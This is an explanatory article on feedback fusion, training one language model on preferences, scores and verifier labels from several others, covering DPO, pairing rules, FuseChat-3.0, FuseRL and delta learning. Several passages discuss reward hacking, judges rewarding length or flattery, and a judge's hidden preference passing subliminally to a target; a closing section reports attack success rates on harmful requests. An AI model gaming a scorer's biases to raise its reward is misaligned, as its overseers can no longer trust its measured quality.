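# Feedback fusion: training one language model on the preferences, critiques and verifier labels of several others

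## Source models, target models and the feedback that passes between them

Feedback fusion trains one large language model, the target model (some papers call it the pivot model), on judgements about answers. A judgement may be a preference between two answers, a numerical score, a written critique, a correction, or a label marking an answer correct or incorrect. Several other models, the source models, contribute answers, probabilities or judgements to the training data. The method does not copy weights between models, and the target model runs by itself after training.

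Using feedback from other models is appealing mostly for practical reasons. Cai, Gu and colleagues (2026) report in their survey *From Parameters to Behaviors* that Hugging Face, a public model repository, hosted more than two million models by June 2026. These models differ in size, design and strengths. Yang, Wan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Weighted-Reward Preference Optimization for Implicit Model Fusion* that merging models' weights works only when the models have identical architectures and sizes. Text and verdicts can come from models of any architecture or size, including commercial models whose weights are not public.

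### What a target can learn from

Cai and colleagues define model fusion by two conditions. The developer builds one target model from several sources by combining their parameters, aligning their internal representations or distilling their output behaviour, and the finished target answers queries without the complete source models. The second condition rules out ensembles, which run several models on every query and pool the predictions, and routers, which pick a model for each query, because both still need the source models. Feedback fusion belongs to the behavioural branch, which uses only the sources' outputs.

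A source model's output can take the form of probability distributions. A language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. For Llama 3, that means about 128,000 numbers per position (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*). Distribution fusion trains the target to reproduce these probabilities. The FuseLLM method, from *Knowledge Fusion of Large Language Models* (2024), compares the distributions that several sources produce for the same text and continues the target's training on the most accurate ones. The distributions carry a lot of information, but they are hard to use across model families. One model may treat "learning" as a single token while another splits it into "learn" and "-ing", so their lists of probabilities don't line up.

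Demonstrations are simpler. A source writes an answer, a chain of reasoning or a record of tool use, and the target learns to imitate it, including its mistakes and mannerisms. The developer needs only the text that the source wrote.

Feedback indicates how good an answer is, or which of two answers is better. It carries much less information than a distribution, which supplies 128,000 numbers per position, or a demonstration, which supplies one token per position. A preference supplies only one ordering for two entire answers. But feedback can give the target an example of what to avoid, which imitation cannot.

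Yang and colleagues call matching distributions explicit model fusion, and learning from the sources' outputs implicit model fusion. Implicit fusion also includes the method in *InfiFPO* (2025), where each source contributes the probability it assigns to a whole answer. That probability is a single number however the source splits the answer into tokens, so there is no need to match vocabularies.

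### Where feedback stops counting as fusion

Cai and colleagues count preferences, critiques and verifier labels as fusion when they transfer "identifiable source behavior". They exclude reinforcement learning on a bare reward, in which the model writes answers, receives a number for each, and shifts towards the ones that scored well. If a language model supplies only that number, they argue, training has not distilled any of that model's output behaviour. They also exclude using a language model as a judge, since judging evaluates outputs and does not by itself build a target.

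Scores and reward signals also appear in their list of what feedback fusion transfers, so the type of signal is not enough to answer the question. The answer depends on whether something recognisable of the source reaches the target model. Four cases show how far this test applies.

In one pattern, several models answer the same prompts, a single judge (a language model prompted to score or compare answers) ranks the answers, and the target trains on the ranking. The UltraFeedback dataset and the Zephyr model follow this pattern, and Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as the source of most popular datasets for this kind of training. The pattern clearly passes the test, and the survey lists Zephyr as feedback fusion. But the target mostly learns the behaviour of the models that wrote the answers, because training moves it towards the text of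 the answers the judge preferred.

In the reverse arrangement, the target writes all the answers and several judges rank them, so the target receives no text from any source. Under the survey's wording, this arrangement qualifies if the judges provide preferences, but not if they provide scores that are used directly in reinforcement learning. This distinction is strange because a preference is often just the sign of the difference between two scores, so a developer could make the excluded method qualify by discarding information.

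Whether a judge's own character passes to the target in such a set-up is partly an empirical question, and the evidence is limited. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) found that a judge's hidden preference for an animal could pass to a small target trained only on that judge's scores. They established this in 17 of 48 set-ups, and the effects were small. Each score was the probability the judge assigned to the text, which carries much more information than a verdict. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) found that transfer was weak and often ran in the wrong direction when the judge instead picked a winner in generated text. Together, these results fit poorly with any rule that admits preferences and excludes scores.

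A unit test written by a source model is harder still to classify. A unit test is a short program that runs a piece of code on a known input and checks the output. The source writes the test, the target writes the code, and an ordinary computer runs both and returns a pass or a fail. If the test is good, any other competent source would have written one that gave the same label, so on a strict reading nothing identifiable has passed from the source to the target. But if the test never tries an empty input, code that crashes on empty inputs passes, the target learns to write such code, and this gap does come from that particular source. The strict reading therefore counts the test as fusion only when it is defective, which cannot be what anybody intended. A looser reading treats the choice of what to check as source behaviour and so counts every such test as fusion.

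That looser reading would also include a reward model trained on many models' answers. A reward model gives an answer a numerical score meant to reflect its quality. Yang and colleagues count training one on various models' outputs as implicit fusion, because the reward model learns the differences in capability between them. Under Cai and colleagues' rule, a target that then trains on the reward model's scores receives only a bare reward. The reward model itself doesn't qualify as the fused target, because it writes no answers and Cai and colleagues' formal definition requires a target with a distribution over outputs.

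The survey acknowledges that boundary cases can be read in more than one way, and these two probably have no correct reading. It is safer to identify what enters the target's training loss and which model produced each part of it, which requires some mathematics.

### From the probability of an answer to a reward

Write $x$ for a prompt and $y$ for an answer made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_m$. The model's probability for the whole answer is the product of its probabilities for each token given everything before it:

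$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} \pi(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}).$$

If the tokens of a three-token answer have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the answer has probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09. This product becomes very small for answers of ordinary length, so practitioners add the logarithms of the token probabilities instead. In this example, the sum is about −2.41. Log-probabilities are never positive, and a value closer to zero means the model is more likely to write that answer.

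Supervised fine-tuning, the usual way to learn from demonstrations, trains a model to imitate a given answer by raising the log-probability of each token in it. It does not use comparisons between answers.

To learn from comparisons one needs a preference pair, meaning two answers to one prompt with a label for which is preferred, and an assumption linking labels to quality. The standard assumption is the Bradley-Terry formula. It gives each answer a reward $r(x,y)$ and sets the chance that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

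$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two options with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen. If their rewards differ by 1, the option with the higher reward has about a 73% chance, and if they differ by 2, about 88%. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula for these probabilities from an older theory of human choice, in which the rater perceives each option's reward plus a random error and picks whichever looks larger. The formula holds if the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve.

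The formula depends only on the difference between rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes nothing. It also assumes that errors are unrelated to the content of the answers. If a judge reliably favours long answers, the formula cannot treat that as error, and a model fitted to the judge's labels will include length in the reward.

Fitting a reward model means choosing its parameters to make the observed labels as probable as possible. For each pair of a preferred answer $y_w$ and a dispreferred answer $y_l$, training reduces the loss $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. The reward model is often a language model with an extra layer on top that outputs one number.

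Lambert describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally have the language model write answers and optimise it against the reward model's scores. In feedback fusion, other models do some or all of the labelling that humans do in RLHF, and the mathematics stays the same.

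The last step needs a brake. A reward model is accurate only for answers resembling those it learned from, and a language model free to chase the score will leave that territory. So the objective contains a penalty for distance from a fixed reference model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the instruction-following model from which training started:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

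The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the answers that the new model writes. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to answers and grows as those probabilities diverge. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. The penalty also helps to preserve variety, since without it the model can end up producing only a few high-scoring answers.

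### Direct preference optimisation

RLHF requires keeping several models in memory and generating new answers throughout training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that developers can pursue the same objective without a separate reward model or a reinforcement-learning loop. Feedback fusion mainly relies on this method, known as DPO, and its derivation is short enough to follow in full.

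Both terms of the RLHF objective are averages over the answers that the model $\pi$ writes, so they combine into one. Dividing by $\beta$ and changing the sign turns the maximisation into a minimisation:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\right].$$

Now define a new distribution by taking the reference model and reweighting each answer by the exponential of its reward:

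$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting $\pi^*$ into the expression above gives $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The constant does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best possible model is $\pi^*$.

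The optimal model favors a higher-reward answer over a lower-reward one by the reference model's odds multiplied by $e^{\text{gap}/\beta}$, where the gap is the difference in reward. With $\beta = 0.1$, a gap of 0.2 multiplies the odds by about 7.4. A smaller $\beta$ makes the same gap change the odds more.

This does not yet help anyone train a model, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer and nobody can compute it. The useful move is to run the equation backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

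$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

So a reward can be written in terms of the model that is optimal for it. And since Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, the term with $Z(x)$ cancels. Put the target $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$, apply the loss used for fitting reward models, and the DPO loss for one pair appears:

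$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

Each of the two terms in the brackets is an internal reward. Yang and colleagues use this phrase to distinguish the quantity from the score of an external reward model. The internal reward measures how much more likely the target model has become to produce an answer since training began, so it can be high even for a terrible answer.

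An invented pair of answers illustrates the arithmetic. Let $\beta$ be 0.1, and suppose the reference model assigns a log-probability of −42 to the preferred answer and −40 to the dispreferred one. The target starts as a copy of the reference. The table shows two different results that training might produce.

| | At the start | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, preferred answer | −42 | −40 | −45 |
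| Log-probability, dispreferred answer | −40 | −45 | −54 |
| Internal reward, preferred | 0 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| Internal reward, dispreferred | 0 | −0.5 | −1.4 |
| Margin between them | 0 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Modelled chance of the observed label | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Loss | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.29 |

At the start, the target gives the dispreferred answer a higher probability, but the margin is zero because DPO measures change from the target's starting log-probabilities. In outcome A, the preferred answer has gained 2 units of log-probability and the dispreferred answer has lost 5, so the internal rewards are 0.1 × 2 and 0.1 × (−5). Each training step pushes the preferred answer up and the dispreferred one down with a strength proportional to $\sigma$ of the negative margin. That factor is 0.5 at the start and 0.33 in outcome A, so a pair has less effect on training once the target has it in the right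 order.

Outcome B has the lowest loss in the table, even though training made the target about twenty times less likely to write the preferred answer. The loss is low because the probability of the dispreferred answer fell even further. Lambert reports that both probabilities often fall in real DPO runs, that the lost probability may go to answers that appear nowhere in the data, and that the practical effect is not well understood. This is a serious caveat for fusion, because the loss can fall while the target becomes less likely to write the good answers a developer wants it to learn from a source model.

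The original recipe also assumes that the reference model writes both answers in each pair and that humans label them. An answer is strictly on-policy if the target model wrote it, so these answers are on-policy or nearly so. Answers from any other model are off-policy. Fusion with source-written answers is off-policy by design, and a target trained this way may learn a lot about text it would never have produced but little about the text it tends to produce. When the model that generated the data is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues suggest first fitting the reference model to the preferred answers, which narrows the mismatch between that model and the data.

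Researchers disagree about how much the mismatch hurts. The developers of Tülu 3, an open model from late 2024, found that the data should include some answers from the model being trained. On a later view, called Delta Learning, the contrast between the two answers matters more than who wrote them. According to Lambert, the teams behind two open models of 2025, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, independently chose to take preferred answers from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and dispreferred ones from a sibling with 0.6 billion. If this pairing works generally, developers can avoid the expense of a judge by treating the larger model's answer as the better one.

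### Answers and judgement

The DPO loss uses the text of two answers and a label marking which is $y_w$ and which is $y_l$, and the answers and label can come from different sources. If different models write the answers, the target model is trained towards and away from different text. A different judge can only swap $y_w$ and $y_l$ in some pairs, because the loss doesn't include the judge's reasons or how close the decision was.

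Source models can contribute answers or judgements, and the two limit the target in different ways. If the target writes all the answers itself, even excellent judges can only choose among answers it could already write. Stronger sources can supply a proof or a fact that the target would rarely produce, but a judge still has to identify which of their answers are good. A source that corrects a faulty answer supplies both a judgement of the old text and a new answer.

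"Several source models" usually refers to the models that write the answers. Zephyr learned from the answers of several models, which GPT-4 ranked. In WRPO, the method of Yang and colleagues, ten source models write candidate answers and one external reward model, ArmoRM, selects the best. Ten sources provide more varied answers, and the best of these may well be better than anything a single source would have offered. But ArmoRM scores them all, so if it overrates confident prose, adding an eleventh source model does not correct that bias.

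## Building preference pairs from the answers of several models

To build preference pairs from several models' answers, a developer chooses a set of prompts, samples a few answers to each prompt from every source model, scores the answers, pairs two of them, and discards pairs whose labels look unreliable. The developer has the most freedom in picking the two answers, and that choice determines which model's text the target model moves towards, which model's text it moves away from, and how much the scorer's bias affects the labels.

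### The first large datasets

UltraFeedback, a preference dataset from 2023, has about 64,000 samples, and later projects often reuse its prompts. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that its developers drew the answers to each prompt from four models in a pool of 17. The two answers in a pair therefore come from different models and usually differ in style as well as quality. Zephyr's developers then trained their model on answers of this kind, with GPT-4 as the judge.

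Tülu 3 followed the same plan on a larger scale. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) report in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that its developers collected answers to 271,000 prompts from strong models such as Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct. GPT-4o scored the answers at a cost of roughly $10,000. For each prompt, the highest-scoring answer became the preferred one and a lower-scoring answer the dispreferred one. According to *FuseChat-3.0* (Yang, Wan and colleagues, 2025), 22 models supplied Tülu 3's data.

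By late 2024, the answers came from about twenty models, but a single model still judged them. A few developers had dropped the judge. In Intel's orca_dpo_pairs dataset, for example, GPT-4's answer is always preferred to one from a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model.

### Four pairing rules applied to one prompt

An invented example shows how the choice of rule matters. Three source models, A, B and C, each write several answers to one prompt, and a reward model scores them. The best and worst scores are 0.82 and 0.61 for A, 0.79 and 0.74 for B, and 0.55 and 0.40 for C.

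The all-source rule takes the best and worst answers in the whole pool, which here means A's 0.82 over C's 0.40.

For conversational prompts, FuseChat-3.0 takes both answers in a preference pair from the same model. It pairs each model's best answer with its worst, then keeps the pair whose preferred answer scored highest. In this example, that pair is model A's answer scoring 0.82, preferred over its answer scoring 0.61.

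FuseRL, a method from the same research group at Sun Yat-sen University, keeps one such pair from every source and gives each pair a weight. Zhong, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *FuseRL*, compute the weight of source $i$ for prompt $x$ from $y_i$, that source's highest-scoring answer:

$$w_{x,i} = \frac{\exp\big(r(x,y_i)/\alpha\big)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp\big(r(x,y_k)/\alpha\big)}.$$

This is a softmax, which turns any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to one. The temperature $\alpha$ controls how strongly the weights favour the top source. At a temperature of 0.1, the three best scores of 0.82, 0.79 and 0.55 give weights of about 0.55, 0.41 and 0.04. Each pair's weight multiplies the target's loss on that pair. Only the best answer's score enters the formula, so the score gap within a pair does not affect its weight.

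Geng and colleagues choose the preferred answer by model size, without a scorer. If A is the larger version of a model and C is the smaller, each writes one answer, and the developer labels A's as preferred without reading either.

Now suppose the reward model adds 0.05 to the score of every answer B writes because of its formatting, so that B's scores become 0.84 and 0.79.

| Rule | Original scores | With the bonus for B |
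|---|---|---|
| Best against worst across all sources | A's best over C's worst | B's best over C's worst |
| Best against worst within each source | One pair each from A, B and C | The same three pairs |
| FuseChat-3.0's final choice among those pairs | A's pair | B's pair |
| FuseRL's weights on those pairs | A 0.55, B 0.41, C 0.04 | A 0.44, B 0.53, C 0.03 |
| Larger model over smaller | A's answer over C's | A's answer over C's |

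The bonus changes the all-source pair but not the pairs within each source, which is the main argument for the same-source rule. But FuseChat-3.0 and FuseRL both then compare sources by their best scores, and B's best score includes the bonus. The target then learns mostly from B because the reward model gives B's formatting a bonus.

### How much bias the same-source rule removes

Yang and colleagues claim that pairing answers from one model "eliminates the reward bias caused by heterogeneous response styles" and prevents reward hacking, where a model raises its reward without doing the task better. A simple model of the scorer shows when this holds. Suppose the score of an answer $y$ from source $i$ is

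$$\hat r(x,y) = q(x,y) + b_i + c\,\ell(y) + \varepsilon(y),$$

where $q$ is true quality, $b_i$ is a fixed bonus for the style of source $i$, $\ell(y)$ is the answer's length, $c$ is the reward model's taste for length, and $\varepsilon$ is random error. Subtracting the scores of two answers from the same source removes $b_i$ completely. The length term stays unless the two answers happen to be equally long.

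B's original pair had a gap of 0.05. If the reward model adds 0.02 for every extra 100 words, and B's higher-scoring answer is 300 words longer, then length contributes 0.06 to the gap. Once that is subtracted, the shorter answer is better by 0.01, so the label is wrong. Headings, flattery, a confident tone, or anything else that one model does in only some of its answers can cause the same error.

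FuseChat-3.0's results suggest that length bias remained in its preference pairs, all of which were same-source pairs. The paper compared ordinary DPO with a version that divides each answer's internal reward by its number of tokens. The Llama target averaged 47.3 with the division and 46.2 without it. Yang and colleagues credit the improvement to reducing a length bias "inherent in preference pairs".

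The developers also required the scores in a conversational pair to differ by at least 0.01 and at most 0.1. The lower limit makes sense, since a tiny gap may be noise, and this is the reason that Yang and colleagues give for the filter. It does not explain the upper limit, which throws away the pairs where a small bias is least likely to have reversed the order. (In the invented example, the filter would reject A's pair, which has a gap of 0.21.)

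Same-source pairing also discards evidence about which source is better. For mathematics, FuseChat-3.0 pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one from the same model. If A solves a problem in all five attempts and C fails in all five, neither model yields a pair, even though the contrast between them is clear. An earlier fine-tuning stage recovers part of this information by training the target to imitate the highest-scoring answer from any source, but this also brings back the style bonus.

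### FuseChat-3.0's data and results

The project's four main source models were Gemma-2-27B, Mistral-Large, Qwen-2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B. The targets were five smaller models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The dataset has 158,667 entries, of which 94,539 were used for supervised fine-tuning and 64,128 for DPO.

The labelling procedure depended on the subject:

- For about 81,000 conversational prompts, each source wrote five answers, and the reward model ArmoRM scored them.
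- For about 52,000 mathematics problems, a program compared each final answer with the known solution. ArmoRM's scores then decided which correct and which incorrect answer to use. Two further models, Llama-3.1-405B and a mathematics version of Qwen, also contributed answers.
- For about 16,000 coding problems, each source wrote eight answers. The preferred answer had to pass static analysis and all the supplied tests, and the dispreferred answer had to fail the tests. The developers dropped problems that no model solved.
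- For about 10,000 Chinese prompts, only Qwen-2.5-72B wrote answers. The developers found no suitable reward model for Chinese and so skipped DPO.

The table gives results for two of the targets at the start, after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and after DPO. On AlpacaEval-2 and Arena-Hard, a GPT-4 model compares the target's answers with those of a fixed opponent, and the score is the percentage of comparisons the target wins. The opponent is an older GPT-4 model on Arena-Hard and the judging model itself on AlpacaEval-2. The AlpacaEval-2 score is corrected for answer length. MT-Bench and AlignBench use a ten-point scale, and the remaining scores are percentages.

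| Benchmark | Llama-3.1-8B: start | SFT | DPO | Qwen-2.5-7B: start | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval-2 | 28.3 | 41.3 | 65.4 | 33.2 | 34.2 | 63.6 |
| Arena-Hard | 28.1 | 38.7 | 58.2 | 50.7 | 45.2 | 61.4 |
| MT-Bench | 8.4 | 8.5 | 9.0 | 8.4 | 8.5 | 9.0 |
| AlignBench (Chinese) | 4.6 | 6.3 | 6.7 | 7.5 | 7.4 | 7.6 |
| LiveBench (general) | 27.6 | 30.2 | 32.0 | 35.4 | 33.7 | 33.2 |
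| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 50.0 | 47.8 | 49.2 | 54.1 | 51.7 | 53.0 |
| MMLU-redux (knowledge) | 67.2 | 68.4 | 69.2 | 75.1 | 72.7 | 74.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 33.8 | 37.9 | 34.9 | 34.9 | 38.4 | 33.8 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 85.9 | 87.0 | 88.0 | 91.7 | 92.3 | 91.7 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 50.7 | 54.7 | 55.2 | 75.0 | 72.7 | 73.6 |
| AMC 23 (mathematics) | 25.0 | 30.0 | 37.5 | 52.5 | 45.0 | 57.5 |
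| HumanEval (code) | 69.5 | 69.5 | 71.3 | 85.4 | 81.7 | 79.9 |
| MBPP (code) | 75.4 | 71.4 | 72.0 | 80.2 | 84.1 | 83.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 12.3 | 12.6 | 13.1 | 15.8 | 17.3 | 18.9 |
| Average | 40.5 | 43.2 | 47.3 | 50.0 | 48.9 | 52.9 |

The Llama target gained 6.8 points on average, but about 70% of that came from AlpacaEval-2 and Arena-Hard, where GPT-4 picks a winner. Its mean gain across the other twelve benchmarks was 2.3 points. The Qwen target's average gain of 2.9 points came entirely from the same two benchmarks, since its gains and losses on the other twelve cancel out almost exactly. Among the other targets, Gemma-2-9B gained 4.3 points on average, Llama-3.2-3B gained 5.0 and Llama-3.2-1B gained 2.5.

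Wins on AlpacaEval-2 and Arena-Hard have some value because people use these models for open-ended conversation. But an automatic judge decides those wins, and a target trained to score well with one automatic scorer may score well with another for reasons that have little to do with quality. The mathematics results are better evidence that the Llama target became more capable, because a program can check the answers.

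None of these results isolates the effect of the same-source rule. Yang and colleagues support the rule by comparing their Llama target with Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter model, which scored 7.1 points lower. They attribute the difference partly to Tülu 3's practice of pairing answers from different models, but the two projects also used different source models, prompts, judges, training stages and starting points. Tülu 3 began from a base Llama model without instruction training, while FuseChat-3.0 began from Meta's finished Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. That model averaged 40.5 before any fusion, slightly above the 40.2 that the comparison implies for Tülu 3. A fair test would build same-source and cross-source pairs from one pool of answers and train copies of the same target on each set.

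### Keeping a pair from every source

The FuseRL experiments come closer to a controlled comparison, but they test whether several pairs per prompt are better than one. Zhong and colleagues used about 64,000 UltraFeedback samples, four source models of 27 to 236 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the target model. Each source model wrote five answers to each prompt, and ArmoRM scored them.

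Training has two stages. In the first, FuseSFT, the target model imitates the four highest-scoring answers to each prompt, whichever models wrote them, with softmax weights that favour the better ones. In the second, FusePO, it trains on the weighted preference pairs, one from each source. The baseline resembles FuseChat-3.0's recipe, because it imitates only the best answer and then trains on one pair per prompt, from the best source.

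| Training | AlpacaEval-2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval-2, raw |
|---|---|---|
| Target before training | 28.3 | 28.7 |
| One answer, then one pair per prompt | 67.1 | 69.8 |
| FuseSFT, then one pair per prompt | 68.9 | 73.0 |
| FuseSFT, then a weighted pair from each source | 70.1 | 70.9 |

The baseline already achieved most of the improvement. The extra pairs raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval-2 by 1.2 points and lowered the raw win rate by 2.1. The benchmark has 805 questions, so a win rate near 70% has a sampling error of about 1.6 points if each question counts as an independent trial. It is hard to tell from these numbers whether the extra pairs helped. On Arena-Hard, the full method scored 1.5 points above the baseline with a correction for style and 0.1 points below it without the correction.

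The full method's advantage over the baseline was larger with SimPO and RLOO than with DPO. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval-2 rose from 64.7% to 70.6% with SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model, and from 59.0% to 67.7% with RLOO, a reinforcement-learning method. DPO's baseline was the strongest of the three, so there was less room for improvement.

Using more source models also helped. The full method scored 65.5 on AlpacaEval-2 with Gemma-2-27B as the only source, 69.1 after adding Mistral-Large, and 70.1 with all four sources. Most of the gain came from adding Mistral-Large, which is much bigger than Gemma-2-27B, so it is unclear how much was due to variety and how much to a better source.

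At a low temperature, the weighting can come close to picking one source per prompt, and a small bias in the reward model can decide which one. Zhong and colleagues settled on a temperature of 0.005 for the DPO version, twenty times lower than in the worked example. At that setting, a source whose best answer leads by 0.005 gets 2.7 times the weight of its rival, and one that leads by 0.03 gets about 400 times the weight. The weights probably did not collapse onto a single source, because adding pairs from lower-scoring sources kept raising the win rate. Zhong and colleagues also argue that weighting reduces the variance of the sources' biases, assuming those biases are independent.

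The full run took 11.5 hours, compared with 3.6 for the baseline, because it trained on more pairs. When the researchers cut the number of prompts to 15,000, the run took 3.8 hours and the length-controlled win rate fell to 64.2, below the baseline's 67.1. They describe this as matching the baseline, but only the raw win rate did. A developer with a fixed computing budget might do just as well with more prompts and a single pair for each, although new prompts also cost money to collect and clean.

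In this set-up, first fine-tuning the target on the best source answers mattered far more than who wrote the preference pairs used afterwards. When the researchers fine-tuned the target and then ran DPO on pairs it had written itself, it reached 66.3, almost the same as the 67.1 from source-written pairs. Without the fine-tuning, DPO on the target's own pairs took it only to 51.7.

The full method had little effect on performance outside conversation. Across seven benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, the target's average rose from 53.1 to 53.5, while the baseline's fell to 52.2.

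### Pairs without a scorer

Geng and colleagues tested whether preference training needs good preferred answers. They removed from UltraFeedback every answer by a model about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger, and trained two Llama models on the rest. Training the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate the preferred answers lowered its average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1. DPO on the same answers, each paired with a worse one, raised it to 64.5.

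A toy experiment illustrates the mechanism. A Llama model wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. After the researchers trained it with DPO to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two, it wrote 81 per answer, turning nearly every word into a heading. Training the model to imitate the three-heading answers instead reduced the average to 4.4. When both answers in each pair had three headings, DPO changed almost nothing.

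The target had learned the direction of the difference between the two answers and extrapolated it far beyond either example. The delta learning hypothesis is that training on two answers of different quality can improve a model that already writes better answers than both. The same extrapolation could amplify a judge's bias. If preferred answers tend to be a little longer than dispreferred ones, the target may learn to write answers longer than any in the data.

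Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for a linear classifier. Let $\theta^*$ be the correct parameters, and let two teachers with parameters $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$ label the data, all three vectors having length one. A student that learns to prefer the labels of $\theta_c$ moves, on average, in the direction $\theta_c - \theta_r$. The part of this movement that points towards the correct answer is

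$$\langle \theta_c - \theta_r,\ \theta^* \rangle = \cos(\theta_c,\theta^*) - \cos(\theta_r,\theta^*),$$

which is positive whenever $\theta_c$ is the more accurate teacher, however poor both may be. The rest of the movement comes from the teachers' errors, and it does harm when those errors line up with the student's own. Random errors rarely line up in a space with many dimensions. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, at least nine in ten teacher pairs improve the student once there are more than 2,000 dimensions. Language models that learned from much the same text may share errors more often than random vectors do, so the proof is less reassuring for them.

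The main experiment used Tülu 3's prompts and its partly trained 8-billion-parameter model but replaced the preference data. Qwen-2.5-3B wrote every preferred answer, and Qwen-2.5-1.5B wrote every dispreferred one. Training on these pairs raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original Tülu 3 data. Yet GPT-4o rated the new preferred answers at 3.98 out of 5, against 4.44 for the originals. When GPT-4o relabelled the new pairs, it preferred the larger model's answer in 80.5% of them. Training on its labels gave an average of 62.9, so relabelling brought no overall benefit.

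The size rule has limits. Geng and colleagues trained on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models and found that results improved as the average quality gap grew to about 0.55 points on the five-point scale, then levelled off. Pairing the 72-billion-parameter model with the 32- or 14-billion one made the target worse than before training. In those two runs, the probabilities of both the preferred and dispreferred answers fell. The researchers suspect that the target was unlearning good behaviour, because even the dispreferred answers were far better than its own.

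FuseChat-3.0 and FuseRL pair two answers from one strong source, which could expose them to the same problem. Both first fine-tune the target on source answers, which brings it closer to the text in the pairs and may protect them, though neither project tested this. The two Qwen models that the Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 teams paired are much further apart in size.

A reward model's stylistic biases don't affect the size rule. But the rule ranks the larger model's answer higher for every prompt, so it misses the cases where the smaller model was right.

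### Safety when different models write the two answers

Wang and colleagues tested whether answers from several models work well for teaching a model to refuse harmful requests. They fine-tuned six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, then trained each with DPO on 10,000 prompts, varying only the source of the preference pairs. To measure safety, they gave each model 100 harmful requests and had GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. The attack success rate is the share of responses with the worst rating. The table shows averages over the six models.

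| Preferred answer | Dispreferred answer | Mean attack success rate | Range over six targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target's own best | Target's own worst | 14% | 1–29% |
| Best from 11 models | Worst from 11 models | 22% | 4–39% |
| Original dataset, human label | Original dataset, human label | 26% | 4–41% |
| Best from six similar models | Worst from six similar models | 28% | 3–45% |
| GPT-4o's | Target's own | 54% | 30–66% |
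| A larger model's | Target's own | 55% | 33–69% |
| Human-preferred, from the dataset | Target's own | 57% | 31–69% |

A reward model picked the answers that the table calls best and worst. The three worst results all come from pairs in which the target always wrote the dispreferred answer and never the preferred one. Wang and colleagues think the answers in such pairs are too easy to tell apart. A linear classifier separated GPT-4o's answers from the target's almost perfectly, and the DPO loss fell to near zero within a few steps. The target could have reached that loss by learning GPT-4o's style, without learning anything about when to refuse.

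It is still unclear exactly what the target model learned. For one of these data types, the researchers matched the two answers for length, cleaned up formatting, and matched them for relevance to the prompt. The attack success rate was 51% before these changes and 49%, 60% and 53% after them. The safest models came from pairs of moderate difficulty, and the hardest pairs did worse, so how easily the two answers can be told apart doesn't fully explain the results either.

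The advantage of self-written pairs over the pool of 11 models is less certain. With 100 requests per target, the differences for three of the six targets were three points or less, which chance could easily produce. The order reverses under an older measure, which counts any response without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack. By that measure, attacks succeeded 36% of the time on average with the pool and 54% with self-written pairs, and the pool did at least as well for every target. The older measure is crude, because a model can refuse without using a listed phrase, but the ranking of these two methods does depend on how safety is measured.

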